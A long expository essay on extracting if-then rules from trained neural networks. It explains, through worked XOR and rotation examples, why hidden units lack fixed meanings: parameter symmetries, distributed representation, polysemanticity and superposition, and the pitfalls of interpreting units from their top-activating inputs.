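# Reading rules out of a trained neural network: why hidden units have no fixed meaning and why partial rules must be merged

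## What a hidden unit computes and what a rule about it says

An artificial neural network is a computing system made up of many small, similar parts called units or neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, combines them into one number and passes the result on. Training adjusts how the units combine their inputs until the network answers well on a set of examples, but nobody writes down the steps that lead from a question to an answer. Rule extraction is the attempt to write down those steps afterwards, as statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then the network gives this answer". Researchers first tried this on small classifiers and now attempt something similar with language models. The obvious place to look for rules is among the hidden units, which lie between the network's input and its output. Rule extraction is difficult largely because a hidden unit by itself may not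 stand for anything a person would recognise.

Researchers began to want such rules in the late 1980s, when neural networks competed with expert systems, programs whose knowledge consisted of hand-written rules. A doctor could ask a medical expert system why it wanted a certain test result and get the relevant rule in reply. A neural network had only a long list of numbers. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, complained that a trained network was effectively a black box. Its users had little reason to trust it and could hardly transfer what it had learned to other kinds of systems. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might not reach their full potential without some ability to explain their results. Data mining gave researchers another reason to want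 rules, because the purpose of fitting a model there is to learn something about the data. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, observed that people in that field seldom used networks, partly because training was slow and partly because nobody could understand the result. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on the subject. They date the first method to 1988 and found many papers in the 1990s, then a decline, then a revival in recent years.

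### Units, layers and a network with two hidden units

Write x1, x2 and so on for the numbers that come into a unit. The unit multiplies each of them by a weight, which training has fixed, and adds up the products: w1x1 + w2x2 + … It then passes this weighted sum through a nonlinear function, and the number that comes out is the unit's activation. In the simplest case the function is a step: the activation is 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. A unit fires when its activation is 1. (Many authors move the threshold to the other side of the inequality and call it a bias. The arithmetic is the same.)

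The units in a feedforward network form layers. The input layer holds the data, each hidden layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, and the output layer produces the answer. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

A very small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, h1 and h2. h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, and h2 fires if the same sum exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5. There are four possible input combinations, so a table can show the network's whole behaviour.

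| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. This function is exclusive-or, and no single threshold unit can compute it. Such a unit would have to stay off for the input (0, 0), so its threshold t could not be below zero. It would have to fire when either input alone is 1, so w1 and w2 would both have to exceed t. But then w1 + w2 would also exceed t, and the unit would wrongly fire for (1, 1). Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, notes more generally that a single neuron can solve only linearly separable problems, those in which a straight line (or its counterpart in more dimensions) divides the cases that get a 1 from the cases that get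 a 0.

Each unit of the example has a short rule:

- If x1 = 1 or x2 = 1, then h1 fires.
- If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then h2 fires.
- If h1 fires and h2 does not, then the output is 1.

So h1 computes "or" and h2 computes "and". Hidden units don't get easier to interpret than these, yet no single unit's rule describes what the network does. The rule for h1 gives the wrong output for the network when both inputs are 1. The rule for h2 covers only the case in which h2 cancels h1. The rule for the output unit is correct, but it is stated in terms of h1 and h2, so it tells a reader nothing about x1 and x2 unless they know what makes h1 and h2 fire. Describing the network in terms of its inputs requires merging all three rules. Other networks compute exclusive-or with quite different hidden units.

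The example also shows one reason Craven and Shavlik give for why trained networks are hard to understand. The effect of one input on the output may depend on the values of the others, so we can't determine it by looking at that input alone. Here, changing x1 from 0 to 1 switches the output on if x2 is 0 and off if x2 is 1. Their other reasons are that even a typical network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights, and that training spreads a meaningful property over many hidden units.

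The step function is an idealisation, because the usual training methods need a smooth curve. A common choice in the 1990s was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises gradually from 0 to 1, where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. If it replaces the step in h1, the three possible sums 0, 1 and 2 give activations of about 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82, and "h1 fires" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a cut-off. Towell and Shavlik assumed that every unit in a trained network has an activation near 0 or near 1, and remarked that a slight change to the logistic function would ensure this. Iqbal makes the curve steeper during training by multiplying the sum by a constant above 100, and concedes that treating a graded unit as two-valued can lose precision. The problem is worse for the rectified linear unit, now among the most popular kinds, whose activation is 0 for negative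 z and z itself otherwise. Because this activation has no upper limit, a rule about such a unit has to be stated in terms of ranges of activation.

### When a rule holds

A rule has a premise, which is its list of conditions, and a conclusion. A rule about a network is valid only if the conclusion follows whenever the premise is true, whatever the values of the inputs that the premise leaves out. Craven and Shavlik give the example of a single unit with five inputs, each 0 or 1, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and whose threshold is 9. One rule for this unit is "if x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x5 = 0, then the unit fires". The three inputs in the premise contribute 6 + 4 = 10, and the other two, x3 and x4, together add either 0 or 4. The sum is therefore at least 10, so the unit fires and the rule is valid.

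The rule is also as general as it can be. Without the condition on x5, the sum can fall to 6, which is below the threshold, so the shorter rule fails for some inputs. The unit has two other rules of this kind. One applies when x1, x2 and x3 are all 1, and the other applies when x1 and x3 are both 1 and x5 is 0. Together, the three rules cover every case in which the unit fires.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule more generally as a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is an input, N(x) is the network's output for it, φ is the premise and ψ is the conclusion. The statement must hold for every input, so a single counterexample refutes it. In much of the practical literature, a rule only has to hold for most inputs, and Craven and Shavlik include the word "approximately" in their general definition. They also point out that a rule describes the network together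 with a decision procedure, which turns output activations into an answer. With one logistic output unit, the procedure may be to answer yes above 0.5. With one output unit for each class, it may be to choose the class whose unit has the highest activation. Changing the cut-off changes which rules describe the same network.

### From rules to a rule set

A rule set consists of several rules used together. It also needs a default answer for inputs that satisfy no premise, and a way to settle conflicts when an input satisfies the premises of two rules with different conclusions. Descriptions of networks sometimes leave these out.

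There are two usual ways to settle a conflict. The first is to put the rules in order and let the first one that applies decide. The second is to let all the applicable rules vote, perhaps with more weight for the more reliable ones. The choice can change the meaning of the rules completely. Take these three, with a default answer of 0:

1. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then the answer is 0.
2. If x1 = 1, then the answer is 1.
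3. If x2 = 1, then the answer is 1.

As an ordered list, these rules compute exclusive-or. The input (1, 1) satisfies all three premises, and rule 1, which comes first, makes the answer 0. If the rules vote instead, the same input gets the answer 1 by two votes to one, and the set computes "or". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish ordered lists from decision sets, in which the rules have no order and each is a classifier in its own right. In an ordered list, a rule applies only to inputs that satisfy none of the earlier premises, so rule 2 above cannot be quoted by itself.

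A premise may nest "and", "or" and "not" to any depth, but deep nesting is hard to follow. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) avoids this by joining alternatives with "or", where each alternative is a conjunction of simple conditions. For example, "x1 and (x2 or x3)" becomes "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)". An ordinary set of if-then rules with the same conclusion is already a DNF, with one alternative for each rule. Any logical formula has an equivalent in DNF, but it may be much longer, so some authors allow M-of-N rules, whose premise holds when at least M of N listed conditions hold. This reduces the three rules for Craven and Shavlik's unit to a single premise, which requires x1 = 1 and at least two of the conditions x2 = 1, x3 = 1 and x5 = 0.

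### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network, while accuracy is the share on which they give the right answer. A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. For example, the rule for h1, "answer 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, otherwise 0", agrees with the whole exclusive-or network on three of the four inputs, so its fidelity as a description of that network is 75 per cent. If the data never contain the input (1, 1), the measured fidelity is 100 per cent, even though the rule still disagrees with the network on that input.

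A rule set's fidelity to a network can differ from its accuracy. *NeuroRule* (2026), a method that evolves rule sets to imitate a network, produced rules for three clinical data sets that were mostly a little less accurate than the networks on familiar kinds of data and more accurate on unfamiliar kinds. The higher accuracy is useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but rules can only be more accurate than the network by disagreeing with it, so the result is a warning to anyone using them to learn what the network does.

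Craven and Shavlik note that a finite set of if-then rules can describe exactly any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, because the number of possible inputs is finite. The exclusive-or network is one example. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes networks designed to double as logical formulas, therefore overgeneralizes when it claims that rules extracted after ordinary training leave an "irreducible fidelity gap". The exact rule set may be enormous, however, and Towell and Shavlik saw the task as keeping the errors small "without simply rewriting the network as a set of rules". For networks of this kind, the gap is better seen as a result of keeping the description short.

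### Inside the network or from outside

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed five criteria for sorting extraction methods: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, whether the method works on other kinds of network, and how much the method examines the network's internals, which they called translucency. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that most later surveys have sorted methods mainly by translucency. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper about running networks on small devices, still divides earlier work this way.

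A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combines them into rules that link inputs to outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. For the exclusive-or network, the decompositional method yields the three unit rules above, which still need merging. The pedagogical method tries all four inputs and writes one conjunction for each that produces a 1, giving "(x1 = 0 and x2 = 1) or (x1 = 1 and x2 = 0)". This rule is exact and in DNF, but it doesn't describe h1 or h2. Trying every input is feasible only because the network is tiny. Thirty such inputs would allow more than a billion combinations, so practical methods query the network on only some of them. Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*,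 queries the network to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from the root to a leaf is a rule. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also included a class of hybrids, called eclectic methods, which use knowledge of the network's interior to help a rule learner.

Iqbal describes the drawbacks of both kinds of method. Decompositional methods that search through combinations of weights take exponential time in the worst case and do not transfer easily to other types of network. Pedagogical methods work with almost any model, but they have to relearn something the network has already learned. He also asks why anyone should train rules on the answers of a network that is not fully accurate when the original data are available. One reason is to describe the network, in which case its mistakes belong in the description. Training on the network's answers may also make the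 rules more accurate. The rules that *NeuroRule* learned from networks were usually more accurate than those a comparable method learned without the network, and the paper suggests that this is because a network's answers are more regular than raw data.

Craven and Shavlik call rules about single units "local" and rules about the whole network "global". But most recent authors, including El Mekkaoui and colleagues, use "local" only for an explanation of the network's answer to one particular input, and the word has that meaning from here on.

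### The order of the job

The first step in extracting rules from inside a network is to test whether its units mean anything, because even an exact rule about a meaningless unit is of little use to a reader. The result guides the choice of whether the rules will describe single units, patterns over several units, or the inputs themselves. The next steps are to write partial rules, one for each unit, layer or neighbourhood of an input, and then to merge them into statements about inputs and outputs. Merging tends to lengthen the description, sometimes beyond what a person could read, so it then has to be shortened. Shortening usually reduces fidelity to the network, so the check comes last. It has to test both whether the final rules agree with the network on inputs that weren't used to make them and whether actual readers can work with the rules.

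## Why training leaves a unit without a fixed meaning

The two hidden units of the exclusive-or network were easy to name because a person had picked their weights. Training instead compares the network's output with the correct answer for each example, computes an error from the difference, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Hidden units affect the error only through the output, so two sets of hidden units that produce the same outputs give the same error, even if one set is much easier for a person to read.

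### Two networks with the same answers

A second network for exclusive-or also has two inputs and two hidden units. Hidden unit h1 fires if x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5, h2 fires if x2 − x1 exceeds 0.5, and the output unit fires if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
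| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs match those of the earlier network, but h1 now means "x1 without x2" and h2 means "x2 without x1", where before they meant "or" and "and". The old rule for h1 would be wrong on half of the inputs in the new network. The two hidden layers also discard different information. In the earlier network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of hidden activations, so which input was on cannot be recovered from the hidden layer. In the new network, those two inputs produce different pairs, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same one.

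Neither network makes any errors on the four examples. Many training procedures also add a penalty for large weights, usually the sum of their squares, but this doesn't distinguish the two networks. Each has six weights of size 1, so the penalty is 6 for both.

Ordinary training also produces this kind of variety. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two rectified linear units (ReLUs) on exclusive-or from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions in two families. For each solution, they tabulated how similar the hidden activations were for every pair of inputs. Tables from different families were nearly uncorrelated, although all the networks solved the task.

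The two families give the same outputs for the four examples but compute different functions elsewhere. So do the two hand-made networks if their inputs can take intermediate values. Given (0.6, 0.6), the first network has a sum of 1.2, so only h1 fires and the output is 1. The second has a difference of 0, so neither hidden unit fires and the output is 0. Because four examples don't determine a function on the whole plane, they can't determine the units that compute it.

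A hidden unit can have a clear meaning and still play no part in what the network does. Suppose that either network gets a third hidden unit, which fires if x1 exceeds 0.5 and has an outgoing weight of 0. Its rule is simple, "if x1 = 1, then h3 fires", but it has no influence on the answer. Two copies of a unit with outgoing weights 5 and −5 are also idle, because their contributions cancel. In one example from Theiss and colleagues, duplicating and rescaling an idle unit made one network's similarity table more like that of a network from the opposite family, without changing the function.

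### Rearrangements that change nothing

Even if the data determined the function everywhere, they would not fully determine the units. How much freedom remains depends on the units' nonlinear function.

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If h1 and h2 trade places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows this for a network W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. Reordering the units by a permutation P gives W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Because σ acts on each number separately, P can move outside it, and PᵀP cancels to leave the original network. "Unit 17" in one trained network therefore has no natural counterpart at position 17 in another, even if both learned from the same data.

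In some units, the signs of the weights and bias can also be flipped without changing the network's output. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z). A unit that contributes 3·tanh(2x − 1) to the output can therefore be replaced by one that contributes −3·tanh(1 − 2x). When x is large, the first unit's activation is near 1 and the second's is near −1. The condition "activation above 0.9" in a rule about the first unit becomes "activation below −0.9" for the second.

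A layer of n tanh units has 2ⁿ choices of sign and n! orders, so it has 2ⁿ × n! equivalent arrangements. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) gives this count for each layer. A layer of four units has 16 × 24 = 384 arrangements, two such layers have 384² = 147,456, and a single layer of ten units has about 3.7 billion.

For tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units, these are the only rearrangements that leave the function unchanged. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues give an elementary proof in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) and credit the result to Sussmann, who published it in 1992 for networks with a single output. A unit is redundant if it is constant, if it contributes nothing to the output, or if another unit has the same incoming weights and threshold up to sign. Bioli and colleagues' results also apply to logistic units after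 a simple change of weights. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) uses the same two symmetries in tanh networks of any depth.

Under the theorem, knowing the output of such a tanh network for every input would fix the weighted sum inside each unit, except for its sign and the unit's place in the list. Symmetry therefore leaves only the signs and order of the units arbitrary, so it can't fully explain why they lack a fixed meaning.

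ReLUs are less constrained because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and threshold by 10, divide its outgoing weights by 10, and get the same function. A condition such as "activation exceeds 3" then becomes "activation exceeds 30". Any positive factor works, so there are infinitely many equivalent networks. A penalty on squared weights does help here. An incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 give a penalty of 100.01, whereas two weights of 1 give only 2. Theiss and colleagues found conditions under which choosing the smallest weights leaves only one similarity table for a given function, with each feature weighted by its contribution to that function.

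They also point out that two networks of the smallest possible size can compute the same function without being related by reordering, sign changes and rescaling. The following identity gives an example with ReLUs:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y)

It holds for all x and y, because ReLU(z) always equals z + ReLU(−z) and the three sums on the left add up to zero. For x = 1 and y = 2, both sides equal 3, but only the units for x and y are active on the left, and only the third unit is active on the right. So for ReLU networks, even knowing the function completely may not be enough to determine what the units respond to.

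### Axes that matter and axes that don't

A layer's activations define a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Reordering the units, changing their signs or rescaling them maps each axis onto an axis, but a rotation would mix the axes. Whether a network could be rotated without changing its answers therefore matters a great deal for rule extraction.

If a layer uses an elementwise nonlinear function, one that acts on each number separately, its weighted sums generally can't be rotated without changing what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, derives symmetries of this kind from transformations that commute with the activation function, meaning that they can be applied before or after it with the same result. The next layer's weights can then undo the transformation. Rotation doesn't generally commute with ReLU. For example, rotating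 the weighted sums (1, −1) by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating afterwards gives (0.71, 0.71). No later rotation makes the two results match for all inputs, so the axes of such a layer have a special status and are called privileged.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain both kinds of space. Each block of a transformer has a layer of ordinary hidden units with privileged axes. The residual stream is a list of numbers that runs between the blocks. Every block adds its output to the stream, and later blocks read from it through tables of weights. No elementwise nonlinear function acts on the stream, so we could rotate everything that the blocks write into it, build the opposite rotation into the weights that read from it, and leave the model's answers unchanged, though normalisation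 steps restrict the choice of rotation in some designs. A rule about the 212th number in the stream would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) even holds that it is meaningless to call such numbers neurons.

Privileged axes allow single units to be meaningful but don't guarantee it. The same review notes that a network may still represent a property of the input as a combination of units.

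### Concepts spread over several units

Early neural network researchers knew of this possibility. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the discussion to 1986 work by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart on distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The opposite arrangement gives each concept its own unit. Neuroscientists call such a unit a grandmother cell, after an imaginary brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, recall that the grandmother cell started as a joke. They add that a real brain cell known for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

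A small calculation shows why a distributed representation can defeat rules about single units without losing any information. Let a and b be the strengths of two unrelated properties of the input, or features, and let two units mix them as follows:

u1 = 0.8a + 0.6b
u2 = −0.6a + 0.8b

This is a rotation by about 37 degrees. Three quite different inputs give the same value of u1:

| a | b | u1 | u2 |
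|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 | 6 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The rule "if u1 exceeds 5, then …" applies to all three, although one contains only a and another only b. Yet both features can be recovered exactly from the two units together, since a = 0.8u1 − 0.6u2 and b = 0.6u1 + 0.8u2. For the first row, this gives a = 4.8 + 2.7 = 7.5 and b = 3.6 − 3.6 = 0. The natural condition for a rule here therefore uses a weighted sum of units, such as "0.8u1 − 0.6u2 exceeds 5".

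How much the mixing obscures the features depends on the angle and on the values they can take. If a and b could only be 0 or 1, then "u1 exceeds 0.7" would identify a exactly and "u2 exceeds 0.1" would identify b. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of 45 degrees as its example, and at that angle no cut-off on either unit isolates either feature, even for values of 0 and 1. The calculation assumes that no nonlinear function acts on u1 and u2. A ReLU would replace the −4.5 in the first row with 0, and the same formulas would then give a = 4.8 and b = 3.6, both wrong.

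Units like u1 and u2 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of such units in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and discussion of the possibility to Hinton in 1981. Polysemantic units don't make a network defective. The rotated pair above works perfectly, but we can't describe it by writing one rule per unit.

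### More features than dimensions

In the example, two units carried two features, but a language model may need to track far more properties of a text than it has numbers in a layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, based their search for readable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet on two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second, known as superposition, is that networks represent more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Later work has qualified the first hypothesis. Shi and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which some concepts occupy several dimensions and some quantities vary along curves.

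The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colours. They represent red by the direction (1, 0), green by (−0.5, 0.87) and blue by (−0.5, −0.87), so that any two directions are 120 degrees apart. If r, g and b are the amounts of the three colours, the two units hold

u1 = r − 0.5g − 0.5b
u2 = 0.87g − 0.87b

Both units are polysemantic. To read the amount of red back, we measure how far the point (u1, u2) lies in the red direction. The result is r − 0.5g − 0.5b, which is the correct amount of red plus unwanted shares of green and blue, called interference. The −0.5 is the overlap between two color directions, which is the cosine of the 120-degree angle between them. Any three directions in a plane include a pair whose overlap is at least 0.5 in size. In general, n directions in d dimensions include a pair whose overlap is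 at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))) in size. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions this is only about 0.095, so crowding is much less severe in larger spaces.

Whether the interference does any harm depends on which features occur together:

| features present | red, green and blue as read back | after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
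| red, green and blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, the reading gives the right features at half their strength. With all three present in equal amounts, the two units hold the same values as they do when no features are present, so no method of reading could distinguish the two inputs. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red (r = 1/3, g = b = 0) also produces the same values in the two units as a salmon colour (r = 1, g = b = 2/3).

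Sharing therefore causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose each of the three features is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 0.03 per cent of inputs. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third would instead cause an error in 1 per cent of inputs. By this count, sharing causes fewer errors whenever each feature is present in less than half of inputs. Shi and colleagues reach the same threshold for the squared error when two features lie in opposite directions along a single dimension. They also show that this case requires the nonlinear reading, because the best linear reading explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

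These calculations show that sharing can be useful, but not that training leads to it. A team at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They generated data with known features, passed it through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and trained the network to reproduce the features by the same kind of reading, with a ReLU at the end. They varied how often the features occurred and how much the error on each counted. As Shi and colleagues summarise the results, the trained networks gave some features a dimension of their own, let others share, and dropped the rest. The shared directions often formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In the triangle, each feature has two thirds of a dimension, calculated by dividing its overlap with itself by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including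 itself: 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25).

In some of the experiments, individual units went from representing one feature to representing several as the features became rarer. When each feature was present in 5 to 8 per cent of inputs, five units represented eight features, and all five were polysemantic. At 4 per cent or less, each of ten features corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so when each feature has its own pair, each unit helps represent four features. A rule such as "if units 1 and 2 are active, then feature A is present" works well when features occur one at a time. But suppose that feature A uses units 1 and 2, feature B uses units 3 and 4, and both are present. The four active units form six pairs, so rules of this kind would report four features that aren't there.

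*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off as dividing limited capacity among features. In its simplified model, according to Shi and colleagues, the most important features each get a whole dimension and the least important get none. Features in between may share dimensions if their values have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much rare large values dominate a distribution. A feature that is either present or absent meets this condition if it is present in less than about 21 per cent of inputs. This figure and the threshold of one half in the previous calculation come from different models, so neither should be treated as a constant of real networks.

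Researchers have recently studied how many features can be present at once before the reading fails. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider features that are either present or absent, and a reading that must identify exactly which are present. With n features, d units and suitably spread directions, the reading succeeds for almost all random inputs when the number of features present is up to the order of d / log n. If it must succeed for every possible combination, they can guarantee it only up to the order of √d. Shi and colleagues report that a reading that uses a single table of weights, with no nonlinear step, needs a number of units that grows almost as k² to recover the strengths of any k features present at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can do this with a number of units that grows roughly in proportion to k. These guarantees assume that the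 directions are known, but in a trained network they have to be estimated, which is a separate problem.

### Polysemantic units in networks with room to spare

Units can be polysemantic without superposition, although much informal discussion infers superposition from polysemantic units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* noted in 2022 that the two are related but not the same. Shi and colleagues make the distinction explicit by adopting a definition based on the directions of the features instead of the responses of the units. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some method of reading can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The rotated pair from earlier fails the first condition. In the plane of u1 and u2, feature a has the direction (0.8, −0.6) and feature b has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Both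 units are polysemantic, but there are as many dimensions as features, and the features are not in superposition.

Polysemantic units can also arise by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, shows this with theory and experiments on networks that have at least as many units as features. The initial weights are random, so each feature is by chance connected most strongly to one unit. If training includes some pressure towards few active units, that connection tends to grow while the others shrink, until a single unit represents the feature. Two unrelated features may start with the same strongest unit. If they push the unit in the same direction, they interfere, and the unit ends up representing only one of them. If they push it in opposite directions, a ReLU at the output can prevent the interference, and training then leaves both features on the same unit.

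With n features and m units, the expected number of polysemantic units produced by such accidents is about n²/4m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each pair has the same strongest unit with probability 1/m, and the directions are opposite in about half of these collisions. For 256 features and 256 units the estimate is 64. With 4,096 units, sixteen for every feature, it is still 4. Experiments in this range agreed well with the estimate, but their inputs contained only one feature each, which is when such accidents are most likely. If two features often occurred together, sharing a unit would cause errors, and training would probably separate them more often.

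The kind of rule needed depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. A unit shared by accident may have a good rule of its own, such as "above 0.5 means a dog, below −0.5 means an aeroplane". A rotated pair needs conditions on weighted sums of units. In the colour example, u1 = 0.5 could mean red at half strength or red and green at full strength, and distinguishing them requires a rule that also includes u2. The responses of one unit are not enough to tell which mechanism is at work.

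Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. The most direct evidence on crowding that they describe is a 2026 experiment by Kong and colleagues, who split units into several units with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On symbolic logic tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and raised accuracy, most of all where each unit had carried many features, as one would expect if features had been competing for units. But splitting the units at random worked nearly as well as splitting them with care, so the benefit didn't depend on knowing which features had been competing.

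## Testing whether a unit means anything

Training doesn't guarantee that a unit has a meaning, so the only way to find out is to test it. Researchers first did this by eye. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that examined units in recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. This shows that some units are readable, but it is harder to tell whether a name suggested for a particular unit is right.

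Naming a unit implies two rules. If a unit is a question detector, it should be active whenever the text is a question, and the text should be a question whenever the unit is active. Merging needs both rules because it replaces a condition on the unit with a condition on the input. The network's answers also have to depend on the unit, or the rules won't explain any of them. No single test checks all three requirements, and a poor unit can pass any one test.

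### Reading the inputs that activate the unit

The usual first step is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and read the top ten or so. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of Google's 2018 language model BERT. For each unit, annotators looked for patterns in the sentences from each of four data sets that activated it most strongly. Unit 221 seemed to stand for one simple concept in one data set and something different in another. Across the four data sets, they found about 2.5 patterns per unit.

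They found a pattern in only 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they weren't seeing patterns in everything. But they found one in the top sentences for 80 per cent of units, and for 82 per cent of random directions, which are weighted sums of all the units with random weights. The top sentences for an arbitrary mixture of units were therefore as likely to have something in common as those for a single unit.

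Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text (its embedding space) and to the narrowness of common text collections. The mixed unit u1 = 0.8a + 0.6b from the previous section shows how a narrow collection can mislead. In a set of texts where b hardly varies, the inputs that activate the unit most all have a large a, so a reader will name the unit after a. Another reader, using texts where a hardly varies, will name it after b. Each name fits the texts its reader saw but fails on a wider collection.

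The same thing can happen within one data set if we look only at the unit's highest activations. Suppose that a can reach 10, b can reach only 5, and the two never occur together. Then a can raise u1 to 8, but b can't raise it above 3. Every input with u1 above 3 contains a, so the unit seems to have a single meaning, although below 3 it responds to both features. The rule "if u1 exceeds 3, then a is present" is valid here, but its converse fails whenever a is present but no greater than 3.75.

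Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar difference in Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google. They compared the units in the model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the layers of ordinary hidden units inside a transformer) with the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate such a layer with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. An automated test measured how easily a judge could distinguish the examples that activated each unit or feature. The model's own units scored about as well as the transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activation. Their broader activations formed several clusters, each coherent in itself.

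In many recent models, the sign of a unit's activation also matters. A hidden unit in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other sum. Its activation can therefore be large and positive or large and negative, and the two signs correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the layer's input. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each such unit as two, one for each sign. Sorting inputs by the absolute value of the activation mixes the two groups, and may make a unit look polysemantic when it has one clear meaning for each sign.

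### Comparing units with random directions

The BERT figures show that interpretations of units need to be compared with a baseline. If random directions do as well as units on a test, the units' results don't justify writing rules about them.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a unit in an image classifier with the images that lay furthest along a random direction in the space of activations. They found both sets equally coherent and concluded that the meaning lies in the space rather than in the individual units.

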